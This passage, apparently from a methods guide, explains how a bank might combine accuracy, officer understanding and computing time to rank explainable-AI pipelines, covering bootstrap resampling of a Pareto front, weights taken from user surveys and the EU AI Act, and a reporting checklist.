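Saifullah and colleagues judged two of the faithfulness metrics unsuitable. Monotonicity gives 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are added, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to break the pattern, so most scores were 0. Infidelity, which compares feature scores with the effect of adding random noise to the input, gave nearly the same result for most explainers. Neither metric correlated with the other faithfulness metrics, but the lack of variation is the better reason to discard them, because an uncorrelated metric might be measuring something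 the others miss.

Occlusion was the most reliable explainer overall. It was also among the slowest, but the ranking didn't include computing time, which the researchers discuss separately. They call Occlusion the most "interpretable" method based on complexity metrics and their own inspection of examples, but they didn't test it on readers.

### Uncertainty in the combined result

Each of these rules treats the results as exact, but measurements of understanding are usually much less certain than those of accuracy or time. If the scores of the bank's 55 officers per group have the standard deviation of 17.3 points that Baer and colleagues assumed, the difference between two pipelines has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points. That is more than the 5.7 points between the best pipeline, B, and the worst, D. Rescaling their scores to 1 and 0 hides this uncertainty. The margin of error for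 the difference in accuracy between B and C is about 1.9 points. Timing errors are unlikely to matter, since C takes over 17 times as long as B.

The bank can carry this uncertainty through to the final result by resampling its own data, a technique called the bootstrap:

1. From each group of 55 officers, draw 55 at random. The same officer can come up more than once, and all of an officer's answers stay together.
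2. Draw 1,000 test applications in the same way, and use the same draw for every model.
3. Draw from the repeated timing runs.
4. Recalculate accuracy, understanding and time, then the front and any combined scores.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each pipeline is on the front.

A researcher with many datasets would resample the datasets first and then the cases within each. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), a study of when language models should stop reasoning, similarly resamples questions first and then the model's recorded attempts at each one.

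Using the same applications for every model is essential. Pipelines C and D use the same model, so if the bank drew separate applications for each, D would look more accurate in about half of the repeats and would be on the front only by chance.

With the bank's invented results, this procedure would put A and B on the front almost every time, C about 86% of the time and D about 26%. C leaves the front when the EBM happens to match or beat the accuracy of the boosted trees and officers also understand the EBM better. D joins the front when its officers happen to do better than C's. If the bank resampled only the applications and timings, D would never be on the front, and its exclusion would look certain.

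The bank should also report how often it gets exactly the same front, which here would be about 60% of the time. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for methods that shorten the reasoning of language models. On one safety test, two methods from the original front stayed on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of the repeats, but the exact set was less stable because nearby methods sometimes joined it.

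The bootstrap accounts only for chance variation in the officers, applications and timings. It can't show how other question types or weights would have affected the results.

### Weights from users' tasks

The weights should reflect what people use the explanations for. In two surveys published in 2022, Liao and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers with financial investments to rate the importance of 12 explanation qualities from 1 to 5. The experts considered one of five applications, including loan decisions, while the online workers considered only personal investment. Both groups rated the qualities separately for each purpose, such as auditing a model or deciding whether to follow its advice.

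The purpose affected the experts' ratings significantly, but the application did not. In the combined results, faithfulness scored 4.66 and ease of understanding 3.60 for auditing, compared with 4.10 and 4.24 for judging what a system can do. Online workers and experts disagreed on some points, such as personalization for judging what a system can do, which online workers rated 4.28 and experts 3.63.

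Liao and colleagues suggest turning the ratings into weights for a weighted sum, but warn that the samples were small and that opinions may not match behaviour. The ratings are also too close together to make much difference. If faithfulness and ease of understanding were the only qualities, faithfulness would get 56% of the weight for auditing and 49% for judging what a system can do. The 12 qualities don't include the model's accuracy or computing time, so the bank can't use the surveys to balance its three criteria.

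It is more useful to ask the bank's managers how many extra wrong decisions per 1,000 they would accept if officers understood the model ten points better. Their answer gives the trade-off in real units, which the bank can convert into weights for whatever scale it uses.

Weights within a criterion matter as well. If the question types are weighted by the officers' actual work, the understanding scores are 72.0, 70.6, 64.2 and 75.2, which puts D on the front. With equal weights for the three criteria, B still scores highest when time is measured in seconds, at 0.80 against D's 0.67, but D scores highest when the logarithm of time is used, at 0.67 against 0.64. The bank would have to decide how much a long overnight run matters before choosing between B and D.

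If nobody can justify a particular set of weights, the bank can try many sets. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) describes a technique that repeatedly draws weights at random and records how often each option gets each rank. With the bank's original scores and time in seconds, B ranks first for about 84% of possible weights and C for 16%. With the logarithm of time, B ranks first for 65%, A for 27% and C for 8%. B is therefore a fairly safe choice if the three question types count equally.

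### Weights from law

A law can also determine which properties of an explanation matter most. The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and sets several duties to explain. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten explainers against three groups of provisions:

- Article 86, on explanations for people affected by a decision
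- Articles 13 and 14, on instructions for use and human oversight
- Article 11 and Annex IV, on technical documentation

Each of the ten explainers received a rating from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability. The scores for each group of provisions exclude explainers of the wrong kind. For example, LIME explains single predictions after the fact, so it can't supply the general documentation that Article 11 requires. A property has a weight of 1 if the law makes it mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required. The properties form three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), which count equally in the final score.

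For Article 86, SHAP's ratings convert to 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, an average of 0.80. DiCE, a counterfactual explainer, gets 0.80 for both faithfulness and complexity. Its ratings for robustness are 1 for stability, which is mandatory, and 4 for resistance to manipulation, which is partly required:

(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 2 out of 5, or 0.40

DiCE's average is therefore 0.67. SHAP also has the highest overall score for the other two groups of provisions, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV.

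Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the rankings stayed the same. This is weaker support than it seems, because changing all the weights together has no effect when every property in a category is mandatory. The test also left the ratings unchanged, and these are the researchers' judgments, based on the literature and on initial estimates from ChatGPT that they later revised.

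The scores are useful to the bank mainly for comparing C with D. They do not cover interpretable models that make the predictions themselves, so A and B have no score. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. None of the properties measures what people understand, and the Article 86 score gives credit for sparsity, which was a poor guide to clarity in the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues.

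### Reporting checklist

A report on a combined benchmark should include:

- every pipeline tested, and the reason for leaving out any obvious candidate
- the original results in percentages and seconds, with margins of error, before any rescaling
- understanding scores for each question type, with the number of participants and their background
- set-up time and per-explanation time separately, with the hardware and the number of explanations assumed
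- each threshold, where it comes from and when the team set it
- the Pareto front, and how often each pipeline is on it after resampling
- the weights, who chose them and whether they did so before seeing the results
- the best and worst values used for rescaling, and whether time is in seconds or logarithms
- what the weights mean in practice, such as how many minutes of computing one point of accuracy is worth
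- how the team ranked ties, and the results of tests on pairs of methods
- any metric the team discarded, with the reason
- the ranking after removing each pipeline in turn, and under other defensible weights
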